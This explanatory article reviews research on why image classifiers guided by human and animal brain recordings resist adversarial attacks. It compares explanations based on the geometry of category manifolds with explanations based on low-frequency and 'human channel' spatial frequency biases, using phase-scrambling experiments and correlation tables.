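- Its radius is how far its points spread from the centre. Suppose two round categories have centres 10 units apart. If each has a radius of 4, the nearest pictures are 1 unit from the halfway boundary. With a radius of 2, they are 3 units from it.
- Its dimensionality is the number of directions in which it spreads. A boundary can run alongside a category that spreads in one direction without cutting through it, however long it is. Each additional direction leaves fewer boundaries that avoid the category.

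In the round-category example, an attack that moves a picture's features by 2 units can push some pictures across the boundary when the radius is 4, but none when it is 2. Compact categories could therefore protect a classifier even if the attack moves a picture's features just as far.

The protection from compact, well-separated categories depends on how far an attack can move an image's features, which cannot be measured from clean photographs alone. A network with twice the gap between categories is no safer if an attack can also move its features twice as far. An adversarial image's features may also fall outside every category's manifold, where no ordinary photograph's would. Compact categories are therefore a plausible cause of robustness, but they do not guarantee it.

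#### From the brain to the network

In a talk listed in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025) session on neural networks, Shao, Zhou and Beck reported that human category manifolds became smaller in radius, lower in dimension and easier to separate along the ventral stream. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues report that guided networks can inherit these properties, and that they predict how much robustness each network gains.

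Recording quality could affect this pattern too. Measurement noise moves each response in a random direction, which makes a category's manifold look wider and higher-dimensional. TO's cleaner recordings might therefore make its manifolds look more compact than V1's even if the two areas arranged categories equally well.

The prediction of robustness gains is also only a correlation, so the researchers devised a more direct test called manifold guidance. Ordinary guidance gives the classifier a target response for each photograph, while manifold guidance supervises only the arrangement of whole categories. In principle, two dog photographs could swap places without penalty, as long as the dog category kept the right position and shape.

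Manifold guidance made networks more robust, and guidance from later brain areas again helped more. Category structure seems to carry at least some of the useful information, so a classifier can benefit without matching the brain's response to each picture. Shao and colleagues say that the method reproduces the ordering of brain areas "qualitatively", which leaves open how much of the original gain it recovers. If the gain were much smaller than the original, details of individual responses would also matter.

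Labels identify which photographs belong together, but a classifier trained on them only has to give the correct category the highest score. Brain responses can add information that labels lack about how tightly images of dogs should cluster and whether they should be closer to images of cats than to images of buses.

Training could make each category more compact without brain data, by penalising the distance between each photograph's features and the average for its category. If this produced the same robustness as manifold guidance at equal compactness, the brain data would be helping only by tightening categories, which can be done without paying for fMRI scans. A second control could keep the brain's category shapes but assign them to the wrong categories. If robustness then fell, the relationships between particular categories would matter as well.

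#### Which geometric property matters?

*Model manifold analysis*, a larger comparison of networks and brains presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, complicates the emphasis on separability. It calculated 12 measures of manifold geometry for 117 networks and tested which ones predicted how well a network matched human responses in the occipitotemporal cortex, a region that includes the later visual areas. Manifold signal-to-noise ratio predicted this match better than capacity or the network's accuracy at recognising objects did.

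Signal-to-noise ratio measures how easily someone could learn to tell two categories apart from a few examples. It rises when the category centres are further apart and falls when variation within a category obscures the difference between them. In a Vision Sciences Society session, Conwell and Bonner presented a larger version of the analysis, with 21 measures and more than 1,200 networks, and again found that signal-to-noise ratio was the better predictor. They argue that the ventral stream may provide general features for recognising objects rather than complete the recognition itself.

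Conwell and Bonner's finding does not contradict the manifold guidance result. They studied which networks resemble the brain, not which ones resist attack, and networks that separate categories well also score higher on their measure. But the finding does suggest that separating categories well is not what makes a network most brain-like, so the benefit of guidance may come from a narrower property than overall separability.

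One possible explanation is the distance between category centres. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025) found that this distance alone drives the differences in classification accuracy across human visual cortex. In an earlier version of the paper, St-Yves and colleagues (2024) reported that accuracy in most network layers instead rises with the number of manifold dimensions.

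This seems to disagree with Shao and colleagues' finding that radius and dimensionality both shrink along the stream. Part of the difference may come from scale. Categories with a radius of 2 and centres 10 apart have the same proportions as categories with a radius of 1 and centres 5 apart. If researchers measure radius relative to the distance between categories, they can't distinguish moving the centres apart from shrinking the categories.

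The disagreement over dimensionality may also arise because the two groups tested different tasks. Learning from a few examples gives only a rough estimate of each category's centre. In a space with many dimensions, the errors tend to point away from the direction that separates the categories, so extra dimensions help. They reduce capacity, however, because the boundary has more directions to avoid. Neither task is an adversarial attack, but training networks to match the brain's category distances, radii and dimensions separately would show which of them protects a classifier.

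### Coarse and fine detail

A third explanation concerns which visual details a network uses. Any image is a sum of striped waves, and a wave's spatial frequency is its number of light-dark cycles across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, a wave of 3.5 cycles per image has stripes that repeat every 64 pixels. At 112 cycles per image, the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent, the stripes repeat every 2 pixels. Low frequencies carry the overall layout of a scene, and high frequencies carry fine texture.

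Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that brain data makes networks more robust partly by shifting them towards low frequencies. They used two measures of frequency preference to test a ResNet-18 regularised with the mouse V1 similarities and a VGG19 trained to predict responses in monkey V1.

The first method used adversarial perturbations. An attacker who can change an image only slightly targets the frequencies the network is most sensitive to, so a successful perturbation shows which frequencies those are. The half-power frequency is the frequency below which half of the perturbation's power lies.

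The second used hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. The reversal frequency is the cutoff between the two at which the network is equally likely to assign either photograph's label. A lower reversal frequency means that the network needs less of the low-frequency photograph to assign its label.

| Measure | Mouse data: without → with | Monkey data: without → with |
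|---|---|---|
| Average smallest adversarial change, in brightness steps | 1.34 → 3.09 | 1.93 → 2.64 |
| Half-power frequency, as a share of the sampling frequency | 0.442 → 0.316 | 0.316 → 0.306 |
| Reversal frequency, as a share of the highest frequency | 0.528 → 0.371 | 0.426 → 0.376 |

The mouse results fit the proposal well. Fooling the network took an adversarial change 2.3 times as large, and both measures moved clearly towards low frequencies. The monkey results fit it less well. The required change grew by 37%, but the half-power frequency barely moved, and the difference was well within the variation between images. The reversal frequency fell, though by less than with the mouse data.

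Li and colleagues (2023) also examined networks that other researchers had made robust without brain data. All of these, including seven adversarially trained networks, were more sensitive to low frequencies than ordinary networks. Adding a fixed blurring layer in front of an ordinary ResNet-18 improved its resistance to attacks and to common image corruptions. This was stronger evidence than the correlations because blurring removes fine detail directly.

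But blurring weakens high frequencies gradually. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels keeps about half of a wave's strength at 28 cycles per image and 6% at 56. Subramanian and colleagues had identified the band between these two frequencies as critical for human object recognition. Noise within this "human channel" severely disrupts recognition, while noise outside it has little effect. A blurred image retains part of the channel, so the benefit credited to low frequencies might have come from there.

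#### A near-perfect correlation

In their 2026 study, Shao and colleagues set out to separate the two possibilities. They first measured where each guided network was sensitive, using PGD perturbations at a bound of 4/255. For each perturbation τ, they calculated the power at every horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v:

P(u, v) = ⅓ × Σ |F(τ_c)(u, v)|²

The sum runs over the three colour channels c, and F is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. The researchers then added up the power in each frequency band and divided it by the total power.

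In every network, including the controls, most of the power was at high frequencies. Guidance produced relatively small shifts from this common pattern, but those shifts followed robustness closely. The correlations below are Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1:

| Band (cycles per image) | Width of one cycle (pixels) | Correlation between a network's share of power in the band and its robustness gain |
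|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | More than 64 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | 16–32 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (human channel) | 4–8 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | 2–4 | −0.81 |

The p-values are consistent with a comparison of ten networks, the seven guided ones and three controls. With ten networks, a ρ of 0.98 is about what two swaps between neighbours in the ranking would produce. The pattern was much the same when Shao and colleagues changed the perturbation bound or attacked with ℓ2 PGD or the fast gradient sign method. The negative correlation at 7–14 cycles shows that robustness did not simply increase as networks moved from fine to coarse detail.

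#### Scrambling the other frequencies

If sensitivity to these bands caused the robustness, training a network to favour them without brain data should make it robust too. Shao and colleagues did this with phase scrambling. Each wave in an image has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark stripes fall. Edges appear where the stripes of many waves line up, so randomising the phases destroys edges and shapes but leaves the power at every frequency unchanged.

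To leave one band recognisable, they mixed each original phase φ with a random phase φᵣ:

φ′ = the angle of [ M × exp(iφ) + (1 − M) × exp(iφᵣ) ]

The mask M is 1 for frequencies that stay intact and 0 for those that are fully scrambled. If the original phase is 0° and the random one is 90°, an M of 0.5 gives 45° and an M of 0.8 gives 14°. Using the same random phases for red, green and blue kept the colours coherent.

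In most conditions, Shao and colleagues replaced 30% of the training images with scrambled pictures for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one. Only the intact band of these pictures contained useful information for the network to learn from. They never scrambled the test images. They trained five ResNet-18s for each version and compared them with networks trained the same way on ordinary photographs.

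| Frequencies left intact | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel only | Lower, and lower still with a stronger bias |
| Below 3.5 cycles only | Similar or slightly higher |
| Those that a blur of 1.5 pixels would keep | Similar or slightly higher |
| Those that a mixture of blurs would keep | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some pictures, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
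| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
| Everything except frequencies below 3.5 cycles | Lower, by a larger amount |

Training towards the human channel raised the networks' sensitivity to it, as intended, but made them easier to fool. Combining the two bands produced a frequency profile closer to that of the guided networks but still reduced robustness. The human channel therefore cannot explain the gain from guidance, despite its correlation of 0.98.

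The case against low frequencies as the main cause is weaker, since favouring them did improve robustness a little. Shao and colleagues object that networks made to favour low frequencies shifted towards them much more than the brain-guided networks did, yet gained less robustness. If the shift were the main cause, a larger shift should have given at least as large a gain.

Filtering out the unwanted frequencies instead of scrambling them produced less precise shifts in sensitivity and no gain in robustness, even when it favoured low frequencies.

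Some of the lost robustness could come from a general decline in classification, since a network trained on scrambled pictures sees fewer intact photographs and may classify less well even without an attack. Robust AUC, the score used here, is not divided by clean accuracy, so a general decline would lower it too. Comparing each network's clean accuracy would show how much of the drop was specific to attacks. This concern applies less to the low-frequency result, because those networks kept or slightly improved their robustness despite the scrambling.

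#### Why the correlation misled

Networks guided by later brain areas had smoother losses, more compact categories, a stronger preference for shape and different frequency profiles. Any property that increases steadily from V1 to TO will correlate with robustness across these networks, whether or not it helps make them robust. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the changes, so tiny shifts can give a value near 1 if they come in the right order.

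The researchers measured sensitivity as each band's share of the total, so a drop in one band raises the shares of the others. Suppose a perturbation has 20 units of power in the human channel, 60 in the highest band and 20 elsewhere. If guidance halves the power in the highest band and changes nothing else, the human channel's share rises from 20% to 29%. Some of the apparent shift towards the human channel could therefore reflect a loss of sensitivity to fine detail.

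A large share of power in a band also means that an attacker can do damage there. Training a network to depend on the human channel may give the attacker a better target, which would explain why this training reduced robustness. In a guided network, the share could instead rise because the network had fewer weaknesses at other frequencies.

Shao and colleagues interpret the frequency shift as a by-product of learning a more human-like arrangement of images. Most of the frequency-trained networks arranged photographs no more like V1, V4 or TO than ordinary networks did. The exception was the strong version of the mixture of blurs, which became modestly more similar to V1 and V4 but remained much less similar than the guided networks. The probabilities listed for that version add up to 80% of training images, not 50%, so a larger share of scrambled pictures may partly explain its greater similarity.

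*Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a poster on the same research, concludes in its full title that these biases "do not explain visual robustness". The paper is more cautious and allows that low frequencies may make a limited contribution. It favours the geometric explanation, in which a network that separates categories well will rely on details that stay stable within a category and differ between categories. The geometric explanation fits the evidence better than the frequency account, because manifold guidance changed robustness in the predicted direction and training towards the human channel did not. But manifold guidance still takes its targets from brain data, so it may transfer other useful properties along with the arrangement of categories.

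#### Tuning built into the network

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that changing the training images may not reproduce how the brain handles spatial frequency. Their method pushed each whole network towards one frequency band, whereas neighbouring cells in the visual cortex respond most strongly to different frequencies, and no area relies on a single band. This tuning may also come from how the cells are wired, such as the size of the region each cell responds to, rather than from what a person has seen. Building similar constraints into a network's architecture might make it robust in ways that training on altered images cannot.

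The blurring layer used by Li and colleagues (2023) is a constraint of this kind, and it improved robustness. But the layer also changes the gradients used in training and in white-box attacks, so its benefit might not come from the frequency preference itself. Testing the network with an attack that uses no gradients could help show whether it does. Shao and colleagues suggest constraining the frequency tuning of individual units to match that of cells in the primate visual cortex, which would test the frequency account without blurring the whole image first.
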